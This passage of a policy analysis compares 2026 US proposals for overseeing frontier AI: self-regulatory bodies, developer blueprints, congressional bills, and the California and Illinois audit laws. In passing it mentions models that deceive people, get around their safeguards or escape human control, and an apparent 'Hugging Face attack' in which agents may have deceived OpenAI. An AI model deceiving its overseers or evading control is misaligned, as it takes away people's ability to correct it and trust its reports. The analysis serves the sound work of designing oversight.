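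The Council on Foreign Relations article accepts that frontier assessment has no settled science. It recommends that a new standards body certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring, rather than a particular model on a particular day, and state openly that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. This suits what auditors can check now. But a procedural audit can miss a dangerous product, as the PIP implants showed. Even an honest developer could follow every step of its safety process and still release a dangerous model if its tests failed to reveal the danger.

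## The proposals for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

Google, Demis Hassabis and Mark Thomas each published a plan in 2026 for a private body to oversee frontier developers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another inside the administration. Google would start by having auditors check whether a developer followed its own safety process. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would have the body test the models. Thomas, who has worked at technology startups and in the White House budget office, would have the body do both and would make membership compulsory by law.

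### Google: audits of procedure first

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization," or FARO. Any company that developed a frontier model would become a member. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not specify the proportions. A federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee FARO.

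Each developer would publish a safety framework stating which safeguards each level of risk requires, how the developer protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. An audit firm under contract to the developer would check once a year whether these attestations were true.

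Google would limit these audits in three ways. Auditors would see a focused set of documents chosen in advance, such as model cards, which are developers' own summaries of their models. The developer could address the auditors' findings before the report was final, and the report would then go to the FARO in confidence.

There are good reasons to protect trade secrets and to keep unfixed security flaws from attackers. But auditors who saw only documents from a fixed list would have less access than at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, where they can test the model. Google also doesn't specify whether the final report would mention problems the developer had fixed. If the report left them out, the FARO could not distinguish a careful developer from one that broke its own rules every year and fixed the problems during each audit.

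Google presents this as a first stage. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors could check whether the models met them. Until then, the government would get early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas, so outsiders would test at least some of the most dangerous abilities from the start.

### Hassabis: tests before release

In July, Hassabis proposed a Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and industry would provide most of the money. The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class," then test such models together with federal agencies and the national laboratories. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, and attempts by a model to deceive people or get around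 its safeguards.

Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own "held-out" tests, which developers would not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass. It would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter.

Hassabis proposes that developers at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release." This makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer could arguably comply by handing over a model two days before launch. Kahn describes the period as "at least 30 days," which would be a much stricter rule. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust," a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, though they would probably want antitrust protection first.

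Defining frontier models by their test scores is more sensible than counting training operations, but scores depend on how the test is run. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly with the harness, so the body would have to specify the harness as well as the score. Hassabis expects companies to want the "Frontier Lab" label for its prestige. Once the label came with a test that could block a sale, some companies might prefer to score just below the threshold.

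The requirement to pass would also apply only to deployment in the American market, so the Standards Body might never have seen the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the plan thoughtful. But *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites a report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg privately told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

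### Thomas: an SRO with a statute behind it

*Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a summary of Thomas's April plan, gives every member company a seat on the board. By July, Thomas wanted the members to elect a smaller group of industry governors instead, because a board with a seat for every company would be too large once it added independent governors. The independents would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. Founding developers might still each get a seat for a transitional period if that was politically necessary to pass the law.

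A federal supervisor would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals, and punish the SRO if it failed to enforce its rules. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write one itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. This combines FERC's power to order a standard from the grid's private regulator with the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules.

Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. CAISI's pre-release testing work would move to a new supervising agency in the department, while its standards work would stay where it is. But CAISI is an unstable base for the new agency. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

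The SRO's examiners would audit a developer's work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. They would be separate from the staff who design the tests. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to settle. The developer could appeal a formal decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and a federal court. The SRO could order extra testing or stricter monitoring, while the supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of models already on sale. Employees who signed off on safety tests might need a personal license from the SRO, which would make them accountable for their own work.

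Thomas would fund the SRO through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If customers spent $300 billion a year on computing in the United States, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $300 million, somewhat less than the PCAOB's budget for 2026. Thomas estimates that a good engineer would cost $1 million a year, so 150 engineers would use up half of the levy revenue.

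A developer that disliked the SRO's decisions could not cut its payments in response. Users of foreign models on American servers would contribute too. The levy would not make the SRO entirely financially independent of its members, though, because Google both develops models and sells computing power.

Most of this plan needs a statute. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers that is exempt from antitrust liability. The developers could form an early version of the SRO and submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval.

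### Foreign and open-weight models

If certification bound only American developers, customers could still buy uncertified models from abroad. Hassabis would apply his framework to frontier models from any country but does not explain how. Thomas gives a more detailed answer.

Foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules but could not vote on them. Thomas thinks making them members would be unworkable because foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for models used in the United States. Thomas concedes that barring cloud hosts and resellers from offering uncertified foreign models would affect businesses more reliably than individuals, who could find ways to use a foreign service directly.

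Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. Thomas would have the supervisor test these models at public expense and keep a registry of those that pass. A business could deploy only a registered model, and would have to attest under penalty that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

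Thomas is right to give the registry to the supervisor. Most of the SRO's members would sell models that compete with the free ones, so they would have a commercial reason to keep rivals off the registry. But the registry would mainly govern companies willing to obey it, because a criminal who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and will not sign an attestation.

This gap grew more important in July, when the Chinese startup Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled more expensive American systems. David Sacks, a White House adviser, blamed America for "tying itself in knots," partly by pushing for government approval of models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In the long run, Google and Thomas want countries to recognize one another's approvals. That would solve the problem only if China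 agreed to test its own developers' models.

### The Treasury-backed plan

Bessent's plan would have created an independent regulator for AI that reported to the SEC. In July Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, but the president had not yet seen it. According to Claims Journal, the plan would have let Wall Street and the AI industry set safety standards together. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and developers wanted to know what the government expected of them before they released a model. The plan would have given banks, which are major customers of AI developers, a larger role than the other plans do.

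Several federal agencies have explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. FERC supervises NERC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association, and the Federal Trade Commission oversees a private authority for horse racing. Kahn is therefore wrong to explain the choice of the SEC as supervisor by claiming that only the SEC has this authority. Congress could choose another supervisor, and Thomas thinks it should, because the SEC cannot evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

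By late August the plan had stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials had circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for the most advanced developers. An order might have created a voluntary body, but only Congress could have made membership compulsory.

In October Bessent called on the developers to police themselves and criticized their leaders' warnings as alarmist. The White House also gave a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's responsibilities, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report on technology’s risks*. The report should arrive around early February 2027 and could revive the idea of a self-regulatory body. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing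 AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump still favors "self-policing" and dislikes anything that might hold the industry back.

### How the published plans compare

| Question | Google | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part? | Developers of frontier models, at first those trained with 10^26 operations | Developers whose models reach certain benchmark scores; voluntary at first | Developers with a model trained with 10^26 operations, by law |
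| Who writes the rules? | The FARO, under a federal agency | The Standards Body, at first in consultation with developers | The SRO; the supervisor approves its rules and can fill gaps |
| Who checks? | Audit firms that developers hire | The Standards Body, federal agencies and outside auditors | The SRO's examiners, with the supervisor as a backstop |
| Who pays? | The industry | Mostly the industry | Computing providers, through a levy |
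| What does a company file, and who reads it? | A public safety framework; attestations and confidential audit reports for the FARO | The model itself, for testing; preferably a public model card | Evidence about the whole life of a model, for examiners |
| What happens if it fails? | A chance to fix the problem; no stated penalty | Nothing at first; later, no deployment in the United States | Extra tests or monitoring; suspension or large fines from the supervisor |

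Thomas's proposal is the most complete, particularly on penalties. It also requires the most from Congress, while developers could start much of Google's or Hassabis's proposal by agreement.

### A regulator with six members

Capture would work differently in a body with a handful of members than at FINRA, which has more than 3,000. Suppose six developers belonged to Thomas's SRO and its board had seven independent governors and five from industry. An election for the five industry seats might produce almost the same board as giving each developer a seat.

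The independent governors would have a majority, but Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win majority support from both the independent and the industry governors. This rule is meant to produce governors whom developers respect. It would also let three of the five industry governors block any independent candidate, including a critic their companies feared. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a large majority of the independent governors override the industry governors' refusal.

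Thomas expects rivalry to encourage enforcement, because each rule will burden some developers more than others, and those that can comply easily will want their competitors to comply too. That may often be true. But six companies that meet repeatedly could also learn not to seek harsh penalties against one another, since any company that does may face one itself later. Rivalry is even less dependable when one developer has invested in another, as Google has in Anthropic.

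One advantage of a small membership is that an AI body could keep examiners at every developer permanently, whereas FINRA plans to visit some firms only every six years. INPO was strict with only 22 members, although they competed less closely than AI developers do.

### Who draws the line, and who can see inside

The definition of a frontier developer determines both who must obey the rules and who votes on them. Established companies might want a low threshold that burdens small rivals, or a high one that exempts some of their own models. Google would let either the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the FARO write the capability test that replaces the initial threshold, and Hassabis would have the Standards Body write it. Thomas would give the decision to the supervisor, with advice from the SRO. This is the safest choice because it would give members less control over who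 joins them. The supervisor could also designate a company that had structured itself to evade the rules.

Access is a more serious weakness. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy observe in the Council on Foreign Relations article that developers now grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Google's fixed list of documents and Hassabis's voluntary start would leave developers much of that discretion. The examiners in Thomas's plan could look at far more, but unless the statute gave them something like FINRA's power to demand information, they would depend on a developer's cooperation, as METR did at OpenAI.

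Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies, and that its findings could themselves be national security secrets. Google suggests hiring staff with security clearances, and Hassabis would involve national laboratories that already handle classified work. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they would make the body more dependent on the government.

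### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute let presidents remove commissioners only for cause. The resulting case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, established that the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that any federal supervisor will now be under political control, and that an independent commission is no better protected from it than an ordinary department.

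He would make the SRO's board independent instead. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. A new president therefore could not replace them all on taking office, the way a president can now replace an agency's leaders.

The supervisor would still answer to the president, and it could reject the SRO's rules or budget and veto new board members. Thomas would let the supervisor rewrite rules only on listed subjects and would require it to give reasons that a court could review. These limits would do more to stop the supervisor from rewriting a rule than from rejecting one.

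A court might also decide, as the Supreme Court did with the PCAOB, that the board exercises government power and that the president must be able to control its members. The AI body would have a better claim to be private if its board chose its own members, but that would not answer Morgan's objection about appointments. A private board would probably be harder to purge than an agency, but it could not function for long if its supervisor wanted it to fail.

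### Objections from outside the industry

Yoshua Bengio has demanded a precise roadmap from voluntary to mandatory testing, which Hassabis's plan lacks. The plan sets no date for the change and does not name anyone to decide when the tests are good enough. The best argument for waiting is that many tests are poor. A law that relied on one as faulty as SWE-bench Pro would block some safe models and let through some dangerous ones. But Congress could require developers to submit their models for testing from a fixed date, without yet requiring them to pass. The supervisor would then decide which tests were reliable enough to block a release.

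In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026) argues that an SRO could be one part of AI regulation but never the whole of it. He also worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that FINRA is a poor precedent for a standalone body because it enforces nearly a century of federal securities law under the SEC, which has its own powers. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it.

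Thomas can reply that his plan includes a statute and an agency that could write and enforce rules when the SRO failed to. Steele's objection is much stronger against a voluntary body, because Congress gave the SEC its powers over the securities markets in 1934, before it authorized private associations of brokers in 1938. Even a weak body may be better than the improvised restrictions of June 2026, as supporters of a voluntary start would say, but developers could cite it as a reason not to pass a law.

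Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, doubts that a self-regulatory organization for AI would stay private except in name. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the stock exchanges to lead in regulating themselves, with the government holding its power in reserve. Self-regulation turned out to have gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the self-regulatory bodies' rules and penalties. Frazier expects an AI body that could block a release to follow the same path and lose its speed.

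Frazier agrees that the government can't evaluate frontier models well by itself, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). His alternative is a set of specialized private evaluators under existing agencies. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the thresholds and minimum standards. Evaluators could compete to develop better tests, but an agency would have to make any decision to keep a model off the market, or review it before it took effect.

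Under this arrangement, a developer might have to satisfy several bodies, because one model can pose all of these risks at once. No existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the risk that a model escapes human control. Competing evaluators could also attract business by being lenient, as rating agencies did, although Frazier proposes minimum standards and cross-audits to prevent that. A single SRO under closer supervision could still pay high salaries and update its tests quickly, even if its decisions to block a model took longer.

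Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy support a new body but think industry money could corrupt it. Even a majority of public governors may not prevent this, because their interests can shift toward those of the companies. Their proposal would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but would use only money from outside the industry to define what counts as safe. Reliable outside funding is hard to find, since Congress can cut an appropriation. A compulsory levy, like the fee that funds the PCAOB, offers much of the same protection if no developer can withhold it. But it would not reduce developers' influence over the board, so the rules for choosing governors would still matter.

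They also doubt that allies would accept international standards set by an American body that American companies fund. Agreements between countries to recognize each other's approvals could help, but only if foreign governments trusted the American tests.

### Plans that rely on government

OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government the role that Google and Hassabis want for a private body. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to test the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response, and could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

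OpenAI would also require an annual outside audit and periodic technical assessments by organizations that CAISI certifies. These assessments would show outside inspectors some of what pre-release tests miss, because they would cover models in internal use and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress in the fall. According to Baker Botts, the bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review each large developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

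The draft leaked and drew strong criticism. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, it would let developers pay their own evaluators and would set such a high bar for blocking a model that critics doubted the government would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. On November 30 Dario Amodei published five principles for legislation, which seem stricter than the draft. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes them as letting the government block internal training and use as well as sales if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

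Jayapal's charter framework goes much further. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before releasing them. Executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. No company could own both AI models and the infrastructure they run on, so Google, which owns both, would have to break itself up. The framework does not yet define an AI company, so nobody can tell how many businesses would need a charter.

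The House plans would also put a government agency in charge. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced, would require independent audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements in these areas. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte.

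Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

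These plans differ most over who could stop a model, and when:

| Plan | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | CAISI could only recommend changes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asked | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape |
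| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The secretary of commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk," including from internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents |
| Gottheimer's American AI Security Act | The NSA, in effect | The developer has not carried out its recommendations, unless the review is late |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Federal authorities | A high-risk system has not won approval; inspectors could also order a shutdown |

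Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents developers have disclosed caused damage on the scale described in Anthropic's draft. The power could still be used, because the draft refers to foreseeable harm and a judge could act before it happened. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade the judge with uncertain test results, which make a model's future behavior hard to predict.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules for frontier models, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override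 the veto.

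## California and Illinois: outside verification written into state law

Two states passed laws on outside verification while Congress was still debating. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Two months later, California set up a system in which the state approves expert verifiers, but developers don't have to use them. The California law began as a much bolder attempt to apply a theory of private regulation.

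### The theory of regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out that theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves have too little reason to be strict. They propose that the government license private regulators and require each AI company to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leave the methods to the private regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government could revoke the license of any that fell short of the required results.

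Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that opted in. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing their models.

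The main worry about both plans is certifier shopping. If developers can choose between certifiers, a strict one will lose business to a lenient one, as happened when bond issuers hired the most generous rating agency. The government's power over licenses is supposed to prevent this. A certificate loses its value if the certifier loses its license, so developers have some reason to avoid certifiers likely to lose theirs.

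That only works if the government can tell which certifiers are lenient. Self-driving cars crash often enough for officials to compare accident rates. But if a certifier's clients have gone five years without helping anyone build a biological weapon, the certifier may have been strict or merely lucky.

Another remedy is to change how private regulators are paid. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han used game theory to study this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), and found that paying regulators only for catching unsafe behavior can backfire. Companies learn to adjust their behavior to how hard the regulators are looking, which leaves regulators with little reason to develop better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money from those that miss a danger they should have found. Someone would still have to re-check the regulators' work to know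 what they had missed. A more direct remedy is to take the choice of certifier away from the developer, as the Gujarat experiment did with polluting factories.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

When it appeared in March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, closely resembled Ball's plan. California's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations," each with its own plan for testing AI and preventing harm. The attorney general could reject a plan but not change it. A designation would last three years, and the attorney general could end it early if a certified model caused significant harm.

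Developers of certified models would have had an "affirmative defense." If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the victim could not have won damages unless the misconduct was intentional. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2025), the defense would also have protected companies that used the model. The committee's staff gave the example of a company that puts self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious faults in their certified AI. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not win a negligence suit against the company or the developer.

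The staff argued that immunity would remove a developer's financial reason to keep looking for dangers once it was certified. They also warned of a "race to the bottom" between certifiers, and noted that each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry.

Other opponents feared there would be too few certifiers. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. With only one or two certifiers, developers could not shop around much, but the attorney general might hesitate to end a designation because that could leave developers without a certifier.

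McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken due care until the victim produced evidence that it had not. This was a much smaller benefit to developers, since the victim in a negligence case normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

By January 2026 the presumption also seems to have been removed. The bill summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no legal protection, although an apparently outdated cost estimate in the same document still mentions the presumption. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives."

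| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | What they would do | Legal benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Certify that developers took care and followed best practice | A defense against injury and damage claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| April 2025 amendments | The attorney general, under new regulations on conflicts of interest | Certify particular models and applications | A presumption of due care that evidence could overcome |
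| January 2026 | A new state commission | Certify models and applications | None in the summary |
| July 2026 amendments | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Judge whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum | A court could consider an audit, but the audit would not settle the case |
| September 2026 law | The Government Operations Agency | Assess risks and choose the methods for doing so | The same |

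The commission in the summer version of the bill would have had seven members and written two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). This objection may help explain why the legislature dropped the commission and its standards. The Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9.

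The remaining legal incentive is weak. The law lets a court treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. Lawyers for consumers had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company met good industry standards, so the provision probably adds little. An audit could even help the victim if the auditor had warned the developer about the danger that later caused the harm. A developer's better reasons to hire a verifier are commercial, such as reassuring customers and insurers.

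### Who can become an independent verification organization

The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for an "independent verification organization" (IVO). The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

An applicant has to prove its competence and submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The state does not prescribe a test, but it must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical skill, and can manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge a developer the market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must not control the IVO's conclusions, and the IVO must not depend on the developer for its management or operations.

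The agency has to write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must consider six kinds of failure:

- not following appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest
- poor records
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

This list omits the 2025 bill's provision for revoking a designation after a certified model caused significant harm. A verifier's status therefore depends mostly on its conduct, whereas Hadfield and Clark would have made it depend on results. A conduct standard is easier to administer when disasters are rare, but a verifier could keep good records, avoid conflicts of interest and still use tests that miss the greatest dangers.

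Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that could affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security information. The law does not require it to publish what it found at any developer.

### AB 1405: a register of AI auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines the term as an audit of the controls or processes required for an AI system to comply with state law.

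Registration is easier to get than IVO status. An auditor tells the state which laws it audits under, what certifications it holds and what procedures it follows, and the agency publishes the information. The agency does not have to test whether the auditor is competent. The register is therefore closer to disclosure than to accreditation, though people can also use it to report misconduct.

Registered auditors may not audit a system they helped build, and they may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Anyone who worked on the subject of the audit as an employee of the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted text does not. An auditor could therefore start negotiating for a job the day after finishing a favorable report, unless the agency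 adds a stricter rule.

The auditor must explain what it could not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. A reader could use this to judge how much confidence the audit deserves, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's standards on independence and reporting, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

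The register will matter more if California starts to require audits. An early version of the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but the legislature removed that requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that several other attempts to require AI audits had also failed to become law by July 2026. Business groups had argued that AI auditing had no proper standards or professional rules. AB 1405 addresses part of that objection, so it could make a later audit requirement easier to pass.

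### The disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, rely on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement.

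Neither law requires an outsider to check the records behind these documents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as Illinois's main addition.

### Illinois: an audit every year

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, with the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its strictest rules apply to "large frontier developers," companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Later fine-tuning counts toward the 10^26. A startup with an equally powerful model but little revenue has to publish basic information and report incidents but does not need an audit.

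Starting in 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This is a very mild legal condition of sale. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The annual audits begin in 2028. By then, each large developer must have a published framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. It also assesses the developer's internal controls and describes any material failures.

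The audit is mainly procedural, and the developer sets its own danger thresholds. The law gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of public documents, but does not mention testing the model. An auditor could argue that it needs to run some tests to check the developer's claims, and the developer could disagree. The audit could therefore involve more access to internal records but less testing than the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels.

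The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, without copying them or taking notes. There are good security reasons for this, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to compare thousands of pages or to defend a disputed finding later.

Illinois does little to prevent auditor shopping. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither can have a financial interest in the other and the payment cannot depend on the result. The state doesn't license auditors or re-check their work, whereas Europe's notified bodies at least need a government's designation. Illinois requires auditors to have experience with experts in frontier safety and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," which hardly exist yet for frontier models.

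### Who sees the Illinois audit

The developer receives the audit report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each removal as far as it safely can. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it on the same grounds, and the law does not clearly give officials a right to see the full version.

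Some information reaches officials without passing through an auditor. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the emergency agency a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Employees who work on serious incidents can also tell the state about a violation or a specific danger, and the law protects them from retaliation.

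A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

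The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to a developer that skips the audit, hides an incident, makes false statements or breaks its own framework. Nobody else can sue under the law. A bad audit could give the attorney general evidence for a case, but it would not take a model off the market. The maximum fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so a developer may worry more about the published findings.

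### What each route can make a developer reveal

| | California's SB 813 | Illinois' SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a large developer have to take part? | No | Yes |
| What does the outsider examine? | Whatever the developer hires it to examine, which can include the model's risks | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
| Who must receive the findings? | The law names nobody | The public and state officials, in redacted form |
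| What happens if the developer refuses? | Nothing | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model is surprisingly good at designing viruses. In California, it could hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to examine a safer public model and leave the unreleased one out. In Illinois, if the developer's framework promised virus tests on internal models, the auditor could ask for the results and report if the developer had ignored them. Without that promise, the auditor would have much less reason to look.

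A voluntary verifier can still learn things that an Illinois auditor might not. A developer that wants to find its own weaknesses could give an IVO weeks of access to a model with safeguards off, and might be more open because it controls who sees the results. But the developers with the most to hide are probably not the most willing to do this.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that customers will become suspicious of any developer that refuses verification. That suspicion may put pressure on developers when a customer, such as a bank, is choosing between similar models. The pressure is likely to be weaker when one developer has a much better model than its rivals, and it does not apply to models that a company never sells.

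The two laws could complement each other. Illinois needs competent auditors, and California is about to decide what counts as competence. A developer could hire a California-approved IVO for its Illinois audit, which would give the public more reason to trust the result. The audit would still be mostly procedural unless Illinois required testing or the developer agreed to it.

### The risk that Congress overrides the states

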